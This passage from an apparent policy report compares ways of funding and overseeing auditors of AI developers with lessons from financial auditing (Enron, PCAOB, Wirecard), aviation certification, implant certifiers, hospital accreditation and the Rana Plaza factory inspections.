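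### Who else could pay?

Somebody has to pay for an audit, and every possible payer has interests of its own.

| Arrangement | Why it may help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pay a levy, and a public body assigns and pays auditors | A developer can't dismiss a critical auditor | Developers may lobby the body that assigns the auditors, and a flat fee rewards quick work |
| The regulator pays from its own budget | The auditor works for the public | Politicians can cut the budget, and officials may prefer not to hear that they missed a danger |
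| The developer's insurer pays | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses a danger | The insurer cares only about losses that its policy covers |
| Customers pay | They want to know whether the product works safely | Each can wait for another to pay, and people who aren't customers have no say |

A levy is closest to the system in Gujarat, though there the researchers raised the money. A levy of 0.2% of revenue would be affordable and would raise $1 million from a developer at the Illinois threshold and far more from the largest ones. Setting the auditors' fees would be harder. A flat fee suited Gujarat because every audit involved three one-day visits. AI audits range from a few days to several person-years, so the public body would have to define the work before setting a fee, and then check that the auditor did the work.

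Government funding avoids that bargaining with industry but depends on the annual budget. The American testing centre's $11 million would pay for about ten audits at $1 million each and leave little for its own tests. An agency that approved a developer's safeguards last year may also be reluctant to pay for evidence that they don't work.

A false clean report costs an insurer money, but only up to the policy limit. Suppose Larkmoor's policy pays up to $50 million, and a $2 million audit would reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. The audit would prevent $10 million of harm on average but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't buy it. Insurers are more likely to be good sponsors of audits for frequent, moderate losses, such as leaks of customer data, than for the catastrophic risks that the Illinois law addresses.

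It is hard to get customers to pay for an audit because its conclusion is easy to share with people who haven't paid. A common explanation for why rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers is that photocopiers let investors pass ratings around for free. The hospital group could split the cost of an audit with Larkmoor's other customers, but the people most at risk from a model that helps criminals may never have been its customers. Some buyers also only want a certificate for their files, as Delve's clients showed.

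Charities and foundations can also fund evaluators, as they do METR. Donors have no reason to want a lenient report, but they can stop giving at any time. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access could still lose that access if its report is critical.

Under smaller reforms, the developer still pays the auditor but has less influence over the result. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront, so that an agency would earn something even if the issuer disliked its rating and went elsewhere. That protects the current fee, but neither the agreement nor Illinois's ban on tying an auditor's fee to its findings protects the next contract. Compulsory rotation has a similar limit. Gujarat already required plants to change auditors after three years, but a reputation for leniency still helped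 a firm win its next client.

Taking away the developer's choice of auditor would do more than changing who pays. Illinois could let developers keep paying while a state agency assigns auditors for fixed terms, sets the minimum work and pays a second team to repeat a sample of the results. The legislature would have to amend the law to do this, and unless it does so before the first audits in 2028, developers will choose their own auditors.

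## What does the record of financial auditing show?

Companies listed on US stock exchanges also pay their own auditors, but since 2003 a national oversight board has inspected the auditors' work. Studies suggest that the inspections improved audits and made investors more willing to believe company accounts. Auditors still expose only a small share of corporate fraud, and some of the companies that committed the worst frauds received clean audit reports for years.

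### What a clean opinion promises

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly "in all material respects". The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which auditing standards describe as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. An error is material if it could change an investor's decision, and auditors often start with a rule-of-thumb threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit.

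Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million. Its auditor might plan the work to find errors of $5 million or more, so a competent audit could miss a $1 million theft by an employee. Auditors also check samples of records. If 10 of the company's 10,000 invoices are forgeries, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including any of them. Auditors improve their chances by picking large or unusual items, but managers who forge documents together can still deceive them.

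Many people take a clean opinion to mean that a company is honest and financially sound, which the auditor never promised. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap. Auditors still have to look for fraud, because reasonable assurance covers material misstatements from fraud as well as from honest mistakes. After a scandal, it can be hard to tell whether the auditor did poor work or the public expected more than an audit provides.

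Accountants also sell a cheaper check called a review, which gives "limited assurance". The accountant mostly asks questions and compares figures, then reports only that nothing suspicious came up.

### How Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated four years of profits by almost $600 million. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts every year.

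Enron hid debts and created artificial profits through partnerships, some of which its chief financial officer ran. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave such a partnership out of its accounts only if independent investors supplied at least 3% of the capital. One partnership, Chewco, did not meet this requirement because Enron's side had secretly funded part of the outside investors' stake.

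In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s. According to an inquiry by Enron's board, Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and a related group of partnerships. Andersen's auditors could not have objected to these arrangements without criticising work that their own firm had helped design.

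A fee that is small for an audit firm can still matter a great deal to the people who sign the report. The $52 million from Enron was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing the client. But Enron was a very important client for the Houston office and for the partner who led the audit. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters. Bass was an in-house accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods.

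Andersen employees shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and collapsed.

Andersen was probably not much worse than its rivals. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) cites studies that found no difference between Andersen's clients and similar companies in how often they had to correct their accounts. Other large firms also sold consulting to the companies they audited. Researchers disagree about whether consulting fees generally made audits worse, so Enron illustrates how this conflict of interest can affect an audit but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

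### What Congress changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which addressed most of the weaknesses that Enron had exposed.

| Weakness | Rule in the Act |
|---|---|
| Auditors earn consulting fees and review their own designs | An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial systems or do its internal audits; tax advice and some other services need approval from the client's board |
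| Auditors grow close to a client | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must change after five years, though the firm may stay |
| Managers choose the auditor | Independent directors hire, pay and supervise the auditor |
| Companies have poor internal controls | Managers must assess the controls, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on them |
| Auditors inspect one another | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms and can punish them |

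Before 2002, the profession ran and paid for its own inspections. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) explains that accounting firms checked each other only once every three years, and that critics doubted that these checks were independent. The PCAOB gets most of its money from listed companies and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. It inspects firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and every three years if they have fewer.

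Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and examine the files. If they think the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion, they ask for an explanation. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they include a finding in a public report, which doesn't name the client. The auditor must do the missing work and correct its methods for future audits.

The PCAOB treats criticisms of a firm's general quality control differently, keeping them secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but their clients may never hear about them. All of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) received such criticisms after their first, limited inspections.

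### Did inspecting the auditors work?

The PCAOB began inspecting nearly all the large US audit firms at about the same time, so researchers had to look elsewhere for a comparison group. Gipper and colleagues compared 4,289 US companies with 579 foreign companies that were listed in the US but whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. They measured how far share prices moved when a company's profits differed from analysts' forecasts, on the theory that investors react more strongly to figures they believe.

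Before the inspections, an earnings surprise of 1% moved a US company's share price by 3.7%. Afterwards, it moved the price by about 4.4%, adjusting for changes at the foreign companies. Other parts of the Act took effect in the same period and could have contributed. But Gipper and colleagues also found an increase among clients of small US audit firms, whose first inspections the PCAOB spread over three years. They compared these clients with other US companies whose auditors were still awaiting their first inspection.

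This is good evidence that investors trusted the accounts more, but investors can be wrong, and the study did not weigh the benefits against the costs. One of the researchers had been a fellow at the PCAOB and another had advised it, though the PCAOB did not fund the study.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, because some governments refuse to let its inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated reported profits less. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, but the two groups of auditors showed no observable difference before the inspections began.

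In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) studied how US auditors responded to criticism between 2010 and 2013. They calculated the share of each firm's inspected audits in which inspectors had found fault with the work on internal controls. The chance that a firm would later issue an adverse opinion on a client's internal controls was 2.0% when that share was at the 10th percentile and 5.2% when it was at the 90th.

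DeFond and Lennox found that the extra adverse opinions auditors issued after being criticised went disproportionately to companies whose accounts were in fact wrong. This is good evidence that the auditors had not simply become harsher to protect themselves. The largest audit firms also charged more after criticism, which suggests that they did more work.

The benefits may extend beyond the audits that inspectors can open. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that foreign auditors improved their work after a first inspection even for clients with no US listing. By contrast, *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that teams can often predict which audits their own firm will inspect, work harder on those, and return to their old level of effort after a good rating. AI auditors would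 presumably do the same, so inspectors should choose files without warning.

### Wirecard and the missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in the Philippines probably did not exist. EY had given it clean audit opinions for about ten years. Wirecard was listed in Frankfurt and was not subject to Sarbanes-Oxley, but Europe had made its own reforms. EU rules passed in 2014 restricted consulting by auditors and required listed companies to change audit firms periodically, and Germany set up a new public audit regulator in 2016.

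An auditor normally checks a cash balance by asking the bank. According to the Financial Times, EY failed for three years to ask the Singapore bank where Wirecard said it kept much of its cash, and relied on documents from the company and a trustee. EY called it an elaborate fraud by several parties that even a thorough audit might have missed. Forged documents can deceive a thorough auditor, which is why auditors ask banks directly instead of relying on documents from clients. In 2023, the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

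The authorities had also been warned. When the Financial Times reported suspected fraud in early 2019, the German financial regulator BaFin banned investors from increasing their bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. It left the accounting questions to a private panel to which Germany had delegated the first check of company accounts. The panel reportedly gave the case to a single employee, who had not finished when Wirecard collapsed 16 months later. Limits on consulting and long relationships remove some of an auditor's reasons to ignore problems, but nobody had done a basic check at Wirecard, and such limits can't replace one.

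### How much fraud do auditors find?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed 10% of them, the SEC 7%, employees 17%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with first exposing the fraud at Enron.

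The 10% figure somewhat understates auditors' performance, because about a third of the cases involved hiding another offence, such as price-fixing, that an audit of the accounts might not reveal. Excluding those cases would raise the auditors' share to 15% at most. The data also omit frauds that auditors prevent or quietly make clients correct before publication.

Auditors had little to gain from exposing fraud. Those who did were more likely to lose the client than those who didn't, and Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that they won other business. After the scandals of 2001 and 2002, the auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24%. A tougher auditing standard on fraud probably helped, but the rise may also be partly due to new auditors examining the books of Arthur Andersen's former clients.

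The same events made it possible to estimate how many frauds nobody had found. Everybody scrutinised Andersen's former clients after Enron, so *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* compares how often frauds that had begun earlier came to light at those companies and at others. If both groups had committed fraud equally often:

share of fraud normally detected ≤ exposure rate under normal scrutiny / exposure rate under intense scrutiny

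For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, normal scrutiny would find at most a third of the fraud. The share could be lower, because even intense scrutiny misses some cases. The paper's best estimate is about a third, with a range of 24% to 45%, which implies that about 10% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year. If Andersen's clients were worse than average, these figures overstate the hidden fraud, but the earlier studies of its audits suggest that they were not.

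Combining the two papers suggests, very roughly, that auditors were the first to expose about 3% of all frauds. Even so, tighter rules could be worth their cost. Dyck and colleagues put the cost of complying with Sarbanes-Oxley at $19.9 billion a year and the cost of fraud at $254 billion in 2004. The Act would therefore pay for itself if it cut the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%.

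Employees also need better incentives to report fraud. In health care, those who report fraud against the government can often collect a share of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. Most employees who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

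In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog article by George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer.

The new board has loosened some rules. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports a proposal to drop a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control. The board also planned to close its office for investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But it has created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).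 Its 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), more than 30 times the budget of the US government's AI testing centre.

In August 2026, the PCAOB published its latest inspection results for the six largest audit firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook) gives the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion.

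| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The deficiency rates overstate how often ordinary audits fall short, because the PCAOB mainly inspects risky ones. The PCAOB (2026) also notes in its report on KPMG that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. Auditors of brokerage firms did much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

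Kramer doubts that the Big Four improved so much in a year. If the earlier trend had continued, their combined rate would have been 14% to 17%, and he calculates that the odds of a fall to 8% by chance are about 1 in 14,000. Auditors can challenge draft findings in private, and he suspects that the board or the SEC removed some, though he admits that this is speculation. The board also didn't publish a study to explain the improvement, although it had published one the year before.

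EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Some of the improvement is probably real, because according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, expected deficiency rates to fall further while the 2025 inspections were still under way. But a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions found that the share of inspected audits with at least one problem had risen since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

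A failure rate can fall because auditors improve or because inspectors become more lenient. Outsiders can't tell which, because the law keeps the draft findings secret. An inspector of AI auditors should at least publish how many draft findings it dropped and why.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

Inspecting the auditors is the most promising idea to copy, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a body like the PCAOB for AI. Inspections could start before experts agree on how safe a model must be. In the reports that DeFond and Lennox studied, inspectors asked whether an auditor had done enough work to support its opinion on a client's controls, and never criticised one for reaching the wrong opinion. An inspector could likewise check whether Larkmoor's auditor ran the tests it reported, followed up suspicious results and saw the logs it cites.

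Separating audits from consulting also makes sense, because some AI evaluators sell advice or safety products. If Larkmoor bought a monitoring tool from its auditor, the auditor would have to judge its own product. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing systems they materially designed, but that rule alone doesn't limit what an auditor earns from advising the same client on other matters. A ban on all consulting for audit clients would go further, but it would leave developers with fewer firms to choose from in a field that already has few specialists. Evaluators could still consult for developers they don't audit, as the Big Four do for other companies.

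The Wirecard case suggests a cheaper precaution, which is to get evidence from someone other than the client. Larkmoor's auditor could ask cloud companies directly how much computing power they supplied and compare the answers with Larkmoor's records.

Financial auditors can compare a company's books with records held by others. One company's sale is another's purchase, and a bank keeps its own record of a customer's cash, so a false figure should conflict with a true one elsewhere. AI auditors can check computing use and spending on chips in this way, but most of an AI audit has no second source. For example, they can't check a claim that a model has no hidden dangerous ability against outside records, because nobody else holds a record of what the model can do.

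AI auditors also lack settled rules like accounting's 5% rule of thumb. The Illinois law requires a judgement on whether a developer has "substantially complied", but there is no convention for deciding whether Larkmoor still qualifies if it skipped three of its 200 tests. US law has required audits of listed companies since the 1930s, and accountants have revised their standards after many failures since then. The AI field has had little chance to do so, and may not be able to wait for disasters to show which checks were inadequate.

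Failure rates and anonymous criticism would also work less well for AI audits, because there are few frontier developers. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025, enough to notice a trend and to publish criticism without identifying the client. An AI audit firm might have only one or two developers as clients, so one deficient audit could make its failure rate 50% or 100%, and readers could easily guess which developer was involved. The inspector would do better to name the developer and describe what the auditor missed than to publish a percentage. Naming the developer would reveal little extra in Illinois, where the developer must publish the audit report anyway.

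## What do aviation, medical devices, hospitals and factories show?

Aviation, medical devices, hospitals and factories are a closer match for AI than financial auditing is, because a failed check in these fields can kill people rather than mostly costing investors money. The record of checking in these fields is mixed. In the three worst failures described here, the checkers either had no duty to look at the dangerous part or knew about a danger and had no duty to tell the regulator.

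| Field | Task | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Checking designs against safety rules | The manufacturer's own employees | Very few deaths on US airlines, then two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad |
| Implants | Checking the maker's quality system | A certifier that the maker chose and paid | The certifier missed a fraud that lasted for years |
| Hospitals | Inspecting hospitals for the US government | Private accreditors that hospitals pay | Patients did about as well as under government inspection |
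| Factories before 2013 | Checking working conditions | Audit firms working for factories or brands | Auditors passed over a building that later collapsed |
| Factories after 2013 | Checking buildings | Engineers working for a joint body of brands and unions | Factories fixed most of the hazards |
| Electrical goods | Testing products | Independent laboratories | Widely trusted, though nobody has measured the effect well |

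### Boeing's employees approved most of the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work, because they know the aircraft well and the FAA has too few engineers. Boeing pays its delegates, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they decide whether a design meets the rules. The FAA is therefore delegating to the company it regulates, not to a third party. The AI equivalent would be a regulator that let Larkmoor's safety team approve Larkmoor's models on the regulator's behalf.

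US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, a period with more than ten million flights a year, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Delegation is only part of the reason, since pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also keep passengers safe. But the record shows that flying can be very safe when manufacturers certify much of their own work.

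Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In both crashes, false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

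Boeing had made MCAS more powerful in 2016 without repeating several of the earlier tests. That year, its engineers asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating, but colleagues largely dismissed the concern. The committee found several cases in which Boeing's delegates didn't pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. The FAA didn't analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. The FAA's draft report concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations, so the rules were also at fault.

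The FAA was in a poor position to find out for itself. Its Boeing office had 24 engineers to oversee about 1,500 delegates. The Department of Transportation's inspector general had reported in 2015 that, in overseeing delegates, the FAA often found paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and not everyone agreed with them. A panel appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft, rather than as a modified 737, would not have made it safer. But the panel wanted the FAA to examine how several changes to an aircraft together affect its crew.

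### What the 96% and 39% figures measure

Critics of the FAA often say that Boeing certified 96% of its own work and that 39% of its delegates felt undue pressure. The 96% figure comes from press reports, and official sources give slightly different numbers.

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Press reports in 2019, citing an FAA official | The share of its own certification work that Boeing was doing by 2018 |
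| 94% | FAA data, quoted by the inspector general | The share of certification activities that four US manufacturers approved for their own aircraft in 2018 |
| 87% | The inspector general's timeline of the MAX | The share of MAX certification tasks delegated to Boeing by November 2016 (79 of 91, up from 28 of 87 in 2013) |
| 39% | Boeing's internal survey, November 2016 | The share of responding delegates who said they had experienced undue pressure |

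The first three figures count tasks but don't reflect how much each one matters to safety. A regulator could delegate 94% of the tasks and keep every dangerous one. The FAA intended roughly this, since it meant to stay directly involved in new and safety-critical designs. The real failure on the MAX was that the FAA didn't understand MCAS, which was both new and safety-critical.

Just over 520 delegates took part in the survey, so the 39% is about 200 people. Four in five of those 200 had faced such pressure more than once. The survey doesn't show how many gave in to it or how many worked on the MAX. The 39% is still worrying even though, as Boeing's chief executive told Congress, 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure.

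Some delegates also had conflicting duties. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document on aviation whistleblowers, an engineer at General Electric described having to prepare engines to pass certain tests and also conduct those tests for the FAA.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can act without pilot input. The FAA must approve each delegate individually and check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on critical features. The Act also bans managers from interfering with delegates and protects manufacturers' employees who report problems.

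An expert panel created by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising its delegates. The panel thought managers could still punish delegates through pay and furlough decisions. A regulator can forbid such retaliation, but preventing it is difficult while the company employs the delegates.

### The implant certifier that didn't check the silicone

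EU law delegates the approval of implants to notified bodies, the kind of certifier the AI Act also uses. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to assess its quality system. In 2010, French authorities found that PIP had been making breast implants with industrial silicone, as Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

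TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP's founder told police he had ordered his staff to hide the fraud from the inspectors. He later received a prison sentence. The company was insolvent, so injured women sought compensation from the certifier.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. According to the London barristers Brick Court Chambers, she argued that its inspectors would have discovered the fraud if they had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Reading them, like asking Wirecard's bank about its cash, would have been an easy way to test PIP's account against someone else's records.

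The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required. The Court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act if it saw evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

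Under this rule, a certifier has to look harder only once it has evidence of a problem, but it is unlikely to find such evidence if it announces its visits and reads only what the manufacturer shows it.

National courts reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had seen nothing suspicious, but in 2020 the court accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. After France's highest civil court intervened in 2018, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris both found the certifier negligent in 2021. French courts took eight years to decide whether the certifier's work was good enough, which is a good reason to specify the minimum checks in advance.

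The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and test samples of its products. It also required notified bodies to apply for designation again under stricter criteria.

The new rules created a bottleneck. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications, but notified bodies had issued only about 2,000 certificates. More than 20,000 certificates from the old rules would also eventually need replacing. Hospitals risked losing safe devices whose makers were still waiting for certificates. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the device's risk.

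The stricter checks were justified, but the EU made every certifier requalify while every manufacturer needed a new certificate. It could have avoided some of the delay by designating enough certifiers first. The AI Act faces a similar risk, because companies can't sell the systems that need certification by notified bodies until those bodies are ready.

### Do accredited hospitals keep more patients alive?

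US hospitals need to pass inspections to receive money from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. A state agency can inspect them, or they can pay a government-approved private accreditor to do it. This gives researchers a rare chance to compare a delegated check with one by public officials.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. The study used records of more than four million admissions of older patients for 15 common illnesses and six types of surgery. It adjusted for patients' age, sex and other illnesses, and for hospitals' size, location and teaching status.

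| Result | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, illnesses | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, illnesses | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The fall in readmissions for illness was statistically significant, but the difference in deaths from illness did not meet the strict threshold that Lam and colleagues had set because they were testing several outcomes. They also found no consistent advantage for hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, which controls more than 80% of the market, over those accredited by its competitors.

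The Joint Commission replied that the two groups were too different to compare, Porter reports in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds, and larger hospitals tend to treat sicker patients. The study's billing records don't show how severe an illness was. Dr Pellegrini's column for the American College of Surgeons, *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), adds that small hospitals rarely perform four of the six operations, so the surgical result is based almost entirely on hip replacements.

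These are serious objections, especially to the surgical result. But the Joint Commission also used the study to claim that its hospitals had 12,000 fewer deaths, a number it got by multiplying the 0.4-point difference by three million admissions. It can't reasonably reject the comparison and also rely on it for that number. Given the study's margin of error, the number could also be anywhere from about 3,000 to 24,000. Lam and colleagues point to a possible bias in the other direction, since hospitals with more money may be more likely to choose accreditation.

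The study can't show whether inspections save lives, because every hospital in it had some kind of inspection. It suggests only that private inspectors did about as well as public ones. Some other research is more favourable to accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), a review, found that accreditation was associated with better results for patients in 15 studies but not in five others. However, the studies that linked it to lower mortality covered only one American and one Danish scheme. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) followed hospitals over time and found no significant improvement and an unexplained rise in deaths.

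Lam and colleagues suggest that accreditors may focus too much on hospitals' procedures and too little on what happens to patients. A procedural AI standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness.

Inspections may also work only while the inspectors are there. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examines the weeks when Joint Commission inspectors arrived without warning. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, patients admitted in those weeks were less likely to die, but mortality then returned to its usual level. Hospital staff evidently did better when someone was watching, which is an argument for monitoring AI developers between audits as well as for not announcing visits.

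The government has checked the accreditors by sending state inspectors to some of the same hospitals. In 2019, 42% of these repeat inspections found at least one serious deficiency that the accreditor had not reported, according to *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), a rule from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A deficiency counts as serious if it substantially limits adequate care or harms patients' health and safety. Some problems may have arisen between the two visits, and inspectors can disagree about what is serious, but this probably doesn't explain all of the 42%. CMS suspended the repeat inspections during the pandemic and had not resumed them when it issued the rule.

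The rule takes effect in June 2027 and addresses two weaknesses. The first is that some accreditors sell advice to the hospitals they inspect. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation organizations, limits fee-based consulting* reports that the rule will ban this before a first inspection, in the 12 months before a later one, and in response to a complaint. Accreditors can still sell advice for two years of every three-year cycle. The second weakness is that "unannounced" inspections can be predictable. Some hospitals told the agency that they knew when to expect one, for example because it came in the same month of every cycle. Under the rule, hospitals must not learn of an inspection until the inspectors arrive.

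Government staff will also accompany accreditors on some inspections. They can then see whether an accreditor's inspectors are competent, but not how carefully those inspectors work when nobody is watching, so the agency should also bring back the repeat inspections.

### Auditors visited Rana Plaza before it collapsed

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before. A bank and shops in the building closed, but factory managers ordered their employees back to work.

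Auditors had visited at least two of the factories in the building. TÜV Rheinland had audited one against a European retail industry code, and Bureau Veritas had audited another for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. These were social audits, which cover issues such as child labour, wages, working hours and fire exits. They didn't require an engineer to inspect the structure, and the owner had added upper floors without proper permission.

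The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a campaign group, complained that TÜV Rheinland's report had nevertheless described the building's construction as good. If so, the auditor gave an opinion on something it had not examined. Survivors and relatives of the dead sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Canada, but Ontario courts dismissed the case in 2017 and 2018, partly because Bureau Veritas had agreed to perform only a limited social audit.

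Brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh within weeks of the collapse, and more than 200 brands eventually joined. The Accord differed from ordinary social audits in almost every important way.

| | Typical social audit | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inspectors | The factory or a brand | A body that brands and unions ran jointly |
| What they checked | Working conditions, mostly through records and interviews | Structure, wiring and fire safety |
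| Who saw the results | The factory and its customers | The public |
| What followed a bad result | Each customer decided for itself | Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused |
| What if a brand did nothing | Usually nothing | Unions could take it to binding arbitration |

The inspectors covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers and found more than 80,000 hazards. By 2018, when the first agreement ended, factories had fixed about 85% of them, though many repairs were late. Unions used the arbitration clause against two brands, and one agreed in 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers.

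The number of repairs is good evidence that factories acted on the inspections, but it doesn't measure how many lives the Accord saved. Bangladesh's government and a separate group of mostly North American brands were making changes at the same time, so there is no unaffected group of factories for comparison.

An experiment that the economist Laura Boudreau published in 2024 offers more rigorous evidence on part of the question. She worked with 29 companies from the North American group and 84 of their suppliers. At a randomly chosen half of the factories, the companies enforced a law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Compliance rose at those factories and some measures of safety improved slightly, with no detectable harm to wages or employment. Pressure from buyers can evidently make factories follow a law that the state enforces weakly. However, the experiment tested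 committees, not the Accord's building inspections.

Large customers of AI developers, such as the hospital group, could make a similar agreement to hire evaluators jointly and stop using any model whose developer refuses to fix a serious fault. But they would have less power than the clothing brands, because a brand could choose among thousands of factories, while only a few companies sell the most capable models. A buyer that dropped Larkmoor might have to accept a worse product.

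### Why product testing has worked better

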